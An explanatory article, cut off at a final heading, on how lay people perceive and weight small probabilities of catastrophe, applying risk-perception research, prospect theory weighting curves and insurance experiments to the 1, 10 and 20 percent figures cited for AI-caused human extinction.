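# How Lay People Perceive Small Probabilities of Catastrophe

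## What counts as a small chance of catastrophe, and where do the AI figures fall?

People often learn about a possible disaster through a number. A doctor gives the chance of a disease, an insurer the chance of a flood, or a regulator the chance of cancer from polluted water. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars study how people without specialist training understand such small probabilities, because insurance, safety rules and medical choices depend partly on how the public perceives risk. They distinguish the stated probability, which is the chance a person is told, from the perceived probability, which is how likely the event then seems to that person.

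Much of this research concerns risks far below 1 percent. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether lay people could tell a safer chemical plant from a more dangerous one when given figures for serious accidents, along with familiar risks such as car deaths for comparison. The figures for artificial intelligence (AI) are much larger. Since September 2026, when statements by researchers at the AI company Anthropic reached millions of readers, many people have heard that AI has a 10 or 20 percent chance of causing human extinction. Findings about chemical plants may not apply to probabilities this large.

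### Ways of writing one chance

A 10 percent chance is the same as 0.1 or "1 in 10". Researchers call "1 in 10" the 1-in-X format because the first number is always 1. Multiplying both numbers by the same factor gives the N-in-NX format, such as "10 in 100" or "100 in 1,000", and leaves the chance unchanged.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability *p* becomes *p*/(1 − *p*). For 10 percent that is 0.1/0.9, or odds of 1 to 9, which a bookmaker would call 9 to 1 against. Someone who misreads "1 to 9" as "1 in 9" gets 11 percent. This error is negligible for tiny chances (1 in 30 million is odds of 1 to 29,999,999) but grows with the probability. For example, 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and "1 in 4" would be 25 percent. In everyday English, people also use "odds" for any probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*,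 an article on the September statements, gives the "odds" of catastrophe as 10 and 20 percent.

Whatever the format, readers also need to know what the number is a share of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends sentences such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", in which "10%" would be equally acceptable. It warns against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which omits the group concerned, known as the reference class. "A 10 percent chance of human extinction" can't be reworded to include a reference class, because there is only one humanity.

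### A ladder of magnitudes

The risk of dying on a commercial flight is a useful low reference point. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, puts it at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Arnold Barnett of MIT divides deaths by passenger boardings, and MIT News reported his result for the safest countries in 2008–2017 as 1 in 33.1 million. For 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, the risk was 1 in 13.7 million worldwide and about 1 in 80 million in the two safer groups of countries. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, measures exposure to a crash without survivors. Its rate is 0.12 per million flights, or about 1 in 8 million, for 2021–2025, and 0.17, or about 1 in 6 million, for 2025 alone, when a crash killed 241 people on an Air India flight. These estimates vary more than tenfold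 with the period, region and measure, but a 1 percent chance is still about 60,000 times larger than the highest of them.

Studies of insurance and pollution typically use chances between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. Experimenters have asked, for example, what people would pay to remove a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1 million from arsenic in drinking water. The chances of dying from two natural hazards are near the top of that range. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist puts an American's chance of dying from lightning at about 1 in 300,000 and from a bee or wasp sting at about 1 in 50,000.

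| Event or use | Chance | How 10 percent compares |
|---|---|---|
| Death on one commercial flight | about 1 in 30 million | 3 million times larger |
| Insurance and pollution studies, low end | 1 in 10 million | 1 million times larger |
| Death by lightning (US) | about 1 in 300,000 | 30,000 times larger |
| Insurance and pollution studies, high end | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times larger |
| Death by bee or wasp sting (US) | about 1 in 50,000 | 5,000 times larger |
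| Low AI extinction figure | 1 in 100 (1 percent) | 10 times larger |
| Middle AI extinction figure | 1 in 10 (10 percent) | the same |
| High AI extinction figure | 1 in 5 (20 percent) | half as large |

The gap in the middle of the table is the main difficulty in applying this research to AI. Even the lowest AI figure here, 1 percent, is a thousand times the top of the insurance and pollution band, and 20 percent is two million times the bottom of it. People who ignore a 1 in 10 million chance may well take a 1 in 10 chance seriously, so it helps to check which probabilities were used to produce each finding. Some experiments did reach the AI range. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* covers number formats from 1 in 10,000, which it labels a very low risk, to 1 in 5, which it labels very high. On that scale, the 20 percent figure for AI would be a very high risk rather than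 a small one.

Few familiar activities carry a risk close to the AI figures. AviationPros, a trade news site, reported an Embry-Riddle study that found a day of skiing to be 73 times as risky as boarding a commercial aircraft, a marathon 200 times and an ascent of Mount Everest 1 million times. If the risk of boarding a flight is 1 in 30 million, the risk would be about 1 in 400,000 for skiing and about 1 in 30, or 3 percent, for Everest. If it is 1 in 80 million, the risk for Everest would be nearer 1 in 80. These estimates are rough, but of the three activities, only climbing Everest has a risk comparable to the AI figures.

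The rungs also differ in their units. A flight lasts hours, while an AI figure may cover a decade, a century or no stated period. Adjusting for this narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Someone who takes 500 flights in a lifetime, at a risk of 1 in 30 million each, faces a total risk of about 1 in 60,000. The choice of unit also greatly changes the ratio between the two risks. Noetel, who chose aviation because most Australians in a survey wanted AI to be at least that safe, puts the gap at 4,000 times. That ratio appears to compare deaths per year. Five Dreamliner crashes a day, at roughly 300 people each, would kill some 550,000 people, compared with about 150 killed in actual flights. The lowest estimate in the same article, a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, is 600,000 times the risk of one flight.

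The COVID-19 researchers warn that a comparison can itself make a risk seem larger or smaller, and that people may find it unhelpful or even manipulative when the two risks are very different in kind. Extinction and a ski accident are that different, so the ladder is a guide only to the size of the numbers.

### Where the AI figures come from

The best-known survey figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed AI researchers in 2023. Among 1,321 respondents, the median chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high answers. When asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, 661 respondents gave a median of 10 percent, although this narrower event should be no more likely. Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the survey data in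 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90 percent of answers to the general question ran from 0 to 70 percent.

Kauk also put the general question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This apparent agreement adds little evidence about the risk itself because, as Kauk notes, the answers probably reflect published polls and other training text.

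Most of the 10 and 20 percent figures that the public hears come from named individuals. Axios's list includes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, at more than 10 percent within a decade, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk, at up to 20 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament that produced lower figures. At the end of the tournament, AI specialists put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Figures of 1, 10 and 20 percent fairly represent what a member of the public is likely to hear, though they don't cover the full range of disagreement.

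The figures also don't all describe the same event, and newspaper readers rarely see the definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In many such catastrophes, most people would survive. The researchers' survey counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it would include a world full of living but powerless people.

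### A degree of belief

The flight figure is a frequency, based on IATA's count of eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025. An AI extinction figure is a degree of belief about an event that can happen only once, meaning how strongly someone expects it given what they know. Two well-informed people can therefore give different figures without either making a counting error.

Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A listener used to failure rates for aircraft or medicines will probably hear a firmer estimate. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with unprecedented events. Karger adds in the 80,000 Hours interview that forecasts of very rare events are hard to score, because probably none of the events will happen, and a forecast of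 1 percent will then look as good as one of one in a million.

The probabilities lay people give can change greatly with how the question is asked. Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. The team then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000 to 1 in 30 million, which happens to match Noetel's figure for the risk of dying on a single flight. When the team later removed the lowest examples from the list, several people picked the lowest one that remained. Karger can't say whether these respondents were badly calibrated or were just using the number to mean "very unlikely".

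Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, showed the same looseness on a podcast. She said she was an optimist about AI and, when pressed for a number, put the chance of catastrophe at about 15 percent.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers most often measure perceived probability by having participants read a stated probability and mark how likely the event seems, on a numbered scale or one with labels such as "unlikely". Other researchers ask how worried people feel or what they intend to do. Pighin et al. (2023) cite work in which the format of a chance affected how many participants said they would have cancelled a hypothetical plan, and Sirota and Juanchich, in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, examine the link between impressions and health choices. The most demanding measure is a choice involving real money. In one such experiment, participants risked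 losing all their points and the cash bonus tied to them, at chances as low as 1 in 10,000.

Perceived probability, worry and willingness to act need not move together. Participants in *Too Worried to Judge* read figures about breast cancer and high blood pressure, either as written frequencies or as rows of icons. With the written frequencies, they rated cancer as less probable (4.39 against 4.86 on average) but worried about it slightly more (5.04 against 4.67). They recommended action much more strongly for cancer (7.34 against 5.38). They had also rated cancer as the more severe disease, which would explain the pattern, because severity can drive worry and action even when people accept that an outcome is less likely. An experiment that recorded only perceived probability would have missed this. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody can attach a real payoff to it, and evidence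 about AI has to rest largely on ratings, worry and stated intentions.

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers assign people to formats at random. In *1-in-X bias*, a set of five experiments with 975 adults, people saw the chance of a disease either in a form like "1 in 12" or in the equivalent form "3 in 36". Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, anxiety and numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers), so a difference in their ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the format. The public survey on AI extinction did not assign formats at random. The same people answered twice, and the "1 in X" wording appeared together with the list of rare events, so it is impossible to tell which of the two changed the answers.

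Random assignment shows that the format of a probability changes how people react to it, but judging which reaction is accurate requires a known rate. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials on the side effects of treatments and found that people perceived higher probabilities from words than from numbers. Because the true rates were known, the reviewers could call the response to words an overestimate. There is no true rate for AI extinction against which to check people's answers.

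Researchers often report the size of such a difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If ratings run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and one format produces an average of 54 and another an average of 50, *d* is 4/20, or 0.2, which is conventionally small. A ten-point gap would give 0.5, a medium effect. Even then, the two groups' ratings overlap heavily. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average would give the higher rating about 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a *d* of 0.2 and 50 percent if the format made no difference.

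The effect size *d* divides the shift in the average by the standard deviation, so the same shift gives a smaller *d* when answers vary more. According to Kauk, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points for the AI researchers' answers and 4.6 for the language models'. A five-point shift in the average would therefore be a *d* of about 0.2 among the researchers and about 1.1 among the models. First reports of an effect also often overstate its size. For example, people buy less when reminded what else they could do with the money. The original *d* for this well-known finding was between 0.45 and 0.85, but a meta-analysis of 39 studies put it at 0.22.

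## How much weight do people give to a 1, 10 or 20 percent chance?

Someone can understand a 10 percent chance and still let it count for more than 10 percent when making a choice. A stated probability's influence on a choice is called its decision weight. The best-known account of decision weights is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Until then, economists had mostly relied on expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In prospect theory, the person multiplies by a decision weight instead, and the weight of an unlikely event is usually larger than its probability.

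People can give a small probability a large decision weight without being mistaken about how small it is. Lottery players, for example, may know their odds exactly and still be attracted by the small chance of winning. Prospect theory therefore predicts what people would pay or accept, but it doesn't directly predict where they would mark a probability on a scale from "unlikely" to "likely".

### How researchers inferred the weights

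Researchers infer decision weights from people's choices because they can't observe them directly. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes an example by the economist Drazen Prelec. Most of his respondents preferred a 2 percent chance of $20,000 to a 1 percent chance of $30,000. The second pair of gambles added a 32 percent chance of $20,000 to each side, so the choice was between a 34 percent chance of $20,000 and a gamble with a 1 percent chance of $30,000 and a 32 percent chance of $20,000. Most people now preferred the gamble that included $30,000. Expected utility theory can't explain the switch, because adding the same thing to both sides shouldn't change which side is better. The switch makes sense if the step from 1 to 2 percent matters more to people than the step from 33 to 34 percent.

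The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that the difference between a 99 percent chance and a sure thing also affects choices more than the difference between 10 and 11 percent. Psychologists call this the certainty effect. Its counterpart is the possibility effect, the large impact of a change from no chance to a small one.

Tversky and Kahneman trace both effects to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change matters less the further it is from a natural reference point. With money, the reference point is usually what a person has now, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $1,010 to $1,020. Probability has two such points, impossibility and certainty. A graph of decision weights against probabilities is therefore steep near 0 and 1 and fairly flat in between.

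To measure the curve, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer displayed a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second round used more closely spaced amounts to narrow down where the student switched from the gamble to the sure amount. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the highest amount the student rejected and the lowest they accepted in that round as the gamble's cash equivalent. Each student received $25, whatever they chose.

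Converting a cash equivalent into a weight requires an adjustment, because losing $400 feels slightly less than twice as bad as losing $200. In the students' choices, the badness of a loss was roughly proportional to the amount raised to the power 0.88. If a sure loss of *c* dollars is as bad as a chance *p* of losing *x* dollars, then *c*^0.88 = *w*(*p*) × *x*^0.88, so the weight *w*(*p*) is (*c*/*x*)^0.88. Losses also counted about twice as much as equal gains, but that factor cancels because both sides are losses. The table applies this calculation to some of the median answers.

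| Gamble | Average loss | Equally bad sure loss | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent chance of losing $200 | $2 | $3 | 0.025 |
| 1 percent chance of losing $400 | $4 | $14 | 0.052 |
| 10 percent chance of losing $50 | $5 | $8 | 0.199 |
| 10 percent chance of losing $200 | $20 | $23 | 0.149 |
| 50 percent chance of losing $200 | $100 | $89 | 0.490 |
| 99 percent chance of losing $200 | $198 | $190 | 0.956 |

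The students would pay more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely loss, and less than the average loss to avoid a likely one. They also overvalued unlikely gains. The median student valued a 5 percent chance of winning $100 at $14. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that overweighting small chances helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

### The AI figures on the curve

Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula with a single adjustable number to these answers. For losses, the median student's number was 0.69:

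*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

An exponent of 1 would make the weight equal to *p*, and lower exponents flatten the middle of the curve. For a 10 percent chance, 0.1^0.69 is 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is 0.930. Their sum is 1.134, which becomes 1.200 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.204 by 1.200 gives a weight of 0.170. The same steps give about 0.040 for 1 percent and 0.257 for 20 percent. The weight is higher than the probability up to about 38 percent and lower above that, so a 50 percent chance gets a weight of 0.454.

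All three AI figures are therefore in the range where people give a chance more weight than its size, but the weights differ proportionally less than the chances do. A 20 percent chance is twenty times as large as a 1 percent chance but gets only about 6.5 times the weight, and doubling the chance from 10 to 20 percent raises the weight by about half.

The first percentage point of probability adds 0.040 to the weight, while each point between 10 and 20 percent adds less than 0.009 on average. Someone who followed the formula would therefore value removing a 1 percent chance of extinction almost half as much as cutting a 20 percent chance to 10 percent, although the second reduction is ten times as large.

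The weight for 1 percent is the least certain of the three. Tversky and Kahneman recommend their formula for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. In the table, the two gambles with a 1 percent chance imply weights that differ by a factor of two, so 20 percent has about 5 or about 10 times the weight of 1 percent, depending on which weight is right. The students never faced a 20 percent chance, but they did face chances of 10 and 25 percent, so the formula has less room for error at 20 percent.

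Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, arrived at a different curve by starting from assumptions about which choices go together. Suppose a person finds $10,000 for sure as good as a coin toss for $30,000, and a coin toss for $10,000 as good as a one-in-six chance of $30,000. Under expected utility theory the last chance would have to be one in four. Prelec assumed that a departure of this kind keeps the same form when the person must win each gamble twice in a row, once the prizes are adjusted. Together with a few more technical conditions, this leads to

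*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^*a*)

where *a* is between 0 and 1. Whatever the value of *a*, weight and probability are equal at 1/*e*, or about 37 percent. With *a* at 0.65, the value Prelec uses to illustrate small chances, the weights are 0.067 for 1 percent, 0.179 for 10 percent and 0.256 for 20 percent. The two formulas nearly agree about 10 and 20 percent. At 1 percent, Prelec's weight is two-thirds higher, which reduces the ratio between 20 and 1 percent to 3.8.

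The choice of formula hardly matters for a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction, but it makes a large difference for much smaller chances. Prelec's curve gives a chance of 1 in a million a weight of about 0.004, more than fifty times the weight of about 0.00007 from Tversky and Kahneman's curve. Anyone predicting how people react to the risks in insurance and pollution studies has to take this difference into account.

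Data from choices give Prelec's curve some support. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Functional Menagerie*, fitted 256 versions of prospect theory to experimental data, and the best one used a weighting curve by Prelec. The general shape also appears without assuming a particular formula or how people value money (the 0.88 used above). *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* reports a test using sequences of related choices, in which each added percentage point counted for less than the one before up to about 40 percent, and for more after that.

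### Replications and differences between people

Twenty-five students are a small basis for a general law, and several famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate, but prospect theory has done much better. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94 percent of the questions and for 12 of the 13 theoretical comparisons, although some effects were weaker than in 1979. This is strong evidence for the pattern of choices, but it doesn't by itself show that 0.69 is the right exponent.

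*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) is a better source for the numbers. It combines 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. Its formula for the curve raises the odds of an event to a power, called sensitivity, and multiplies the result by a second number, called elevation, which moves the whole curve up or down. On average, sensitivity was 0.68 and elevation 0.98. A 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Raised to the power 0.68 and multiplied by 0.98, that becomes 0.220, which converts from odds to a weight of 0.180.

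| | Tversky and Kahneman, losses | Prelec, *a* = 0.65 | Imai and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 percent | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.041 |
| Weight of 10 percent | 0.170 | 0.179 | 0.180 |
| Weight of 20 percent | 0.257 | 0.256 | 0.276 |
| 20 percent compared with 1 percent | 6.5 times | 3.8 times | 6.7 times |
| 20 percent compared with 10 percent | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

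The average from three decades of later work is close to the 1992 result, but individual studies differ widely. The middle half of the sensitivity estimates ran from 0.55 to 0.83. If elevation stays at its average, a 1 percent chance has a weight of 0.073 at the low end of that range and 0.021 at the high end. The weight of a 10 percent chance varies proportionally less, from 0.226 to 0.137. Imai and colleagues could explain only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity with study characteristics such as country or type of participant. The most useful predictor was the method of measurement. Sensitivity was about 0.17 lower when people compared a gamble with a list of sure amounts than when they chose between two options, which suggests that people don't have one fixed curve in their heads.

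Individuals also differ. When the chance of loss was 10 percent or smaller, eight of Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students never preferred the gamble to a sure loss equal to its average loss. Three others preferred the gamble most of the time, as people would if they gave small chances of loss little weight. Students' answers also varied between sessions. Their cash equivalents for the same gamble had a correlation of only 0.55, where 1 would mean that students kept exactly the same order. A weight of 0.170 for a 10 percent chance therefore describes a typical response but would be a poor guide to any one reader of an article about AI. In other experiments, some people give a small risk no weight at all.

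### Is the curve a preference or a mistake?

In prospect theory, the curve reflects people's preferences. They understand the probability correctly, but an unlikely loss matters more to them than its probability would justify. Several economists now think that much of the curve comes instead from difficulty in handling the numbers.

One version of this idea assumes that the mind registers a probability only roughly. It is then sensible to move the rough reading towards the values one usually meets, much as a teacher who half remembers a pupil's mark might guess something nearer the class average. This makes small chances seem too high and large ones too low, which gives the same curve as before without any special taste for long shots or sure things. Imai and colleagues credit Khaw, Li and Woodford; Frydman and Jin; and Vieider with models in which imprecise mental representation of probabilities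 produces apparent probability weighting.

The experiments that Imai and colleagues cite fit this idea. Enke and Graeber found that survey measures of "cognitive uncertainty" predict how insensitive people are to probabilities. Oprea replaced gambles with equally complicated payments that were certain, and the same insensitivity appeared, so attitudes to risk can't be the whole explanation. Oprea and Vieider showed sample outcomes from gambles to people who already knew the chances. The samples contained no new information, yet the insensitivity disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference.

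Imai and colleagues regard such accounts as a promising explanation for the large differences between studies. Vieider, one of the meta-analysis's four authors, also helped develop the rival theory, so some enthusiasm for it is to be expected. Still, the importance of the measurement method also favors these accounts, because prospect theory doesn't explain why a list of sure amounts should flatten the curve, while a theory based on mental effort at least allows for it.

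If the curve is a preference, people who fully understand a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI should still give it extra weight. If the curve comes from rough processing, the weight should depend on how easy the number is to grasp and which other numbers they have seen. The sharp drop in extinction estimates in Karger's public survey is a loose parallel, though it involved beliefs rather than choices. Watching sample outcomes helped with gambles, but nobody can watch a few dozen sample futures and count how many end in extinction.

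### From money to extinction

More than 90 percent of the estimates in the meta-analysis come from gambles for real or hypothetical money. The method used with the students can't produce a weight for extinction, because there is no dollar amount to put in place of *x* and few people could name a sure loss that would be equally bad. The AI figures can still be compared with each other. If extinction has some badness *B*, then a 20 percent chance counts as 0.257 × *B* and a 1 percent chance as 0.040 × *B*, a ratio of about 6.5 however large *B* is. This comparison doesn't work for someone who considers extinction infinitely bad, because any weight above zero then gives the same infinite result.

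People evidently overweight small chances in experiments even when the sums are too large to treat carelessly. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which master's students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even with the largest prizes, the students valued a 5 percent chance of winning at about three times its average payoff. But these stakes are still far smaller than the end of humanity, and Tversky and Kahneman limit their prediction about small chances of loss to outcomes that are "not extreme".

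Some evidence also suggests that the curve would be flatter for extinction. Tversky and Kahneman mention evidence that it bends more when the outcomes are far apart, and no two outcomes are further apart than extinction and ordinary life. In the meta-analysis, sensitivity was about 0.11 lower for hypothetical money than for real money, and about 0.15 lower for other rewards, such as health and time. These differences may have other causes, because the studies also differed in the size of the stakes. Some experiments with emotional outcomes also suggest a flatter curve. If sensitivity were 0.55, the low end of the middle range, a 20 percent chance of extinction would have only 1.4 times the weight of a 10 percent chance and 4.3 times the weight of a 1 percent chance.

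The most serious obstacle is that people may not accept the stated probability. The students had no reason to doubt a stated 10 percent chance, but a person who reads Geoffrey Hinton's figure for AI can decide that he is wrong. Someone might hear 20 percent but still believe 2 percent, the public's first median answer in Karger's survey. By the 1992 formula, that person would give extinction a weight of about 0.062, a quarter of the weight for 20 percent. Disbelief of that size would change the weight far more than the choice between Prelec's curve and Tversky and Kahneman's.

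The certainty effect also appeared among professionals who had to judge the odds for themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between payments that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. In the first problem, 68 percent preferred a sure $25,000 to a gamble that could pay $25,000, $75,000 or nothing. Both options paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. The second problem removed this shared payment, so neither option was certain, and 77 percent chose the one that could pay $75,000.

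The weights may differ from one topic to another. People often prefer to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls rather than one with an unknown mixture, and many prefer bets on topics they know well. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that different kinds of uncertainty need different weighting curves, some of which may lie entirely above others. The curve for AI could be higher or lower than the one for money, and we can't tell which from the results of gambles.

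The students could also easily see when one chance was larger than another, because each of them worked through 56 gambles with chances from 1 to 99 percent. A newspaper reader who sees a single figure for AI extinction has no such series to compare it with, and may distinguish 10 percent from 20 percent less sharply than even the flattened curve implies.

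## Why do some people treat a small risk as no risk?

There may be no typical response to very unlikely losses for a weighting curve to describe. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid for insurance against losing $4 of real money, with the chance of loss ranging from 1 to 90 percent. Average bids were close to the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the amount, except when the chance was 1 percent. At 1 percent, bids formed two clusters, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding far more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

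Small stakes can't be the whole explanation. In case 4 cents had been too little to think about, a second experiment raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1 percent. The same two clusters appeared and persisted over 50 rounds. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums and very small chances of loss, in which many people again wanted to pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

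An average hides a split like this. Suppose 100 people bid for insurance against a 1 percent chance of losing $40. Half bid nothing and half bid $3.20, so the average is $1.60, or 4 percent of the loss. If a loss feels bad in proportion to its size, that average implies a decision weight of 0.04, which is what Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives for a 1 percent chance. Half the bidders give the risk eight times the weight it deserves and the other half give it none, but a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that people give it four times the weight it deserves. The median also hides the split, because it would be zero with 51 zero bids and $3.20 with 49.

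### The threshold account

One explanation for the zero bids is that people ignore a risk if its probability is below some level. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues discussed this idea in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), after a series of laboratory studies. In one, people managed an imaginary farm for five hours, and their pay depended on how well they did. They chose crops and fertilizers and decided whether to insure against each of five natural hazards.

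*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports on a game in which players ran a farm and could insure it against various hazards. Each policy cost $500 and covered an expected loss of $495. The most likely hazard had a 25 percent chance of destroying $1,980, and the least likely had a 0.2 percent chance of destroying $247,500, enough to lose the player the farm. Only 33 percent of players insured against the ruinous loss, compared with 73 percent for the smallest one. This contradicts standard economic theory, under which people should most want insurance against a loss they can't afford.

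Slovic's team also considered whether people become less sensitive to additional losses of money as losses grow, an explanation that doesn't require a threshold. With the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from students' choices, a loss 125 times as large is only about 70 times as bad. That isn't enough to explain the result, because the ruinous loss should still count for about three times as much as the small one once Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting curve is included. However, a 0.2 percent chance is well outside the range for which they recommend the formula.

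The bigger problem is that later experiments often found the opposite preference. *To Insure or not to Insure?* (Theil, 2000) reviews attempts to repeat a simpler game from the 1977 research, in which players drew balls from urns and lost points for a blue one. Hershey and Schoemaker used amounts of money instead of points and found that people preferred to insure against the rare, large losses. Loubergé and Outreville found the same when they mixed up the questions and asked them one at a time. When they grouped the questions as in the original, between 40 and 60 percent of people bought insurance at each level of risk.

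Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna a questionnaire that stated each chance as a number of losses per thousand. Interest in insurance fell steadily as the losses became more likely and smaller.

| Chance of loss | Insured in the farm game | Preferred insurance in Theil's study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | not tested | 60 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 33 percent | not tested |
| 0.5 percent | not tested | 59 percent |
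| 1 percent | 45 percent | 57 percent |
| 5 percent | 52 percent | 42 percent |
| 10 percent | 49 percent | 37 percent |
| 25 percent | 73 percent | 28 percent |

Theil concluded that the 1977 preference was an artefact of the experiment's design. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, tried to remove the flaws of earlier experiments and also found that people bought more insurance against the less likely losses. The 1977 result is therefore a poor basis for concluding that people generally neglect rare disasters.

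The evidence that people differ is stronger. Even in Theil's study, about 40 percent didn't choose insurance against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000, at a price equal to the expected loss. Declining a policy doesn't prove that someone ignores the risk, since a person who cared only about expected losses would have no reason to prefer insurance at that price. A bid of zero is better evidence, because the bidder won't pay even a cent for insurance. The 1993 bids are therefore more useful than the 1977 purchases for judging whether thresholds exist.

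Ignoring some risks is also sensible. Slovic and his coauthors point out that people have limited time and attention, a finite "reservoir of concern", and couldn't live productively if they worried about every falling elevator, bursting dam and exploding television. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue in *Neglecting Disaster* that people who expect little benefit from learning the true probability of a rare event may not make the effort to find it out. Such people can then ignore risks below some threshold, even if they would choose rationally once they knew the probability.

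Neither of the standard weighting curves has a threshold below which a risk counts as zero. As a chance gets smaller, its weight shrinks more slowly than the chance itself, so the overweighting becomes more extreme. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) show that people who followed such curves would fully insure against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at unfair prices. Because real people don't do this, al-Nowaihi and Dhami conclude that a realistic curve must overweight low probabilities but underweight extremely low ones.

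Some people's behavior can be explained without a threshold, though. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* describes a web experiment in which people learned the probability of a hurricane and the loss it would cause, then made insurance decisions over several periods. The behavior of 63 percent of them was consistent with expected utility theory.

### Floods and earthquakes

Low demand for disaster insurance has puzzled governments for decades. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone parts of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Many didn't know they could buy insurance or misunderstood its terms, and many had little idea how likely or damaging a disaster would be. Even subsidies of 90 percent had failed to increase sales of flood insurance, so price was not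 the main obstacle.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) report in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that most of those interviewed expected no federal aid at all, so hope of a government rescue probably doesn't explain why they treated the risk as no risk. Most seemed not to have considered how they would recover, as one would expect if the risk had never passed their threshold.

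*Public Attitudes Toward Policy Instruments for Flood Risk Management* reports similar results from a more recent Canadian survey. Of the participants, 23 percent had bought insurance against overland flooding, 57 percent hadn't and 20 percent didn't know whether they had it. Yet 80 percent thought that homeowners in designated flood areas should have to buy it, so some people evidently support mandatory insurance without having bought it themselves.

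Failing to insure also doesn't mean that people underestimate the probability. *Flood insurance is a driver of population growth in European floodplains* draws on evidence that people generally overestimate the chance of a flood and underestimate the damage. Its model gives households a probability misperception of about 5, where 1 would presumably be accurate. The values vary so little that nearly every simulated household overestimates the chance. If real homeowners split as the bidders did in 1993, this average would be wrong for many of them.

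These surveys are weak evidence about how people respond to stated probabilities, because most homeowners had never seen a number for their own house and had mainly their experience to judge by. If the chance of a flood is 1 percent a year, about 82 percent of people who have lived in a place for 20 years have never seen one there.

### Reading the odds or sampling them

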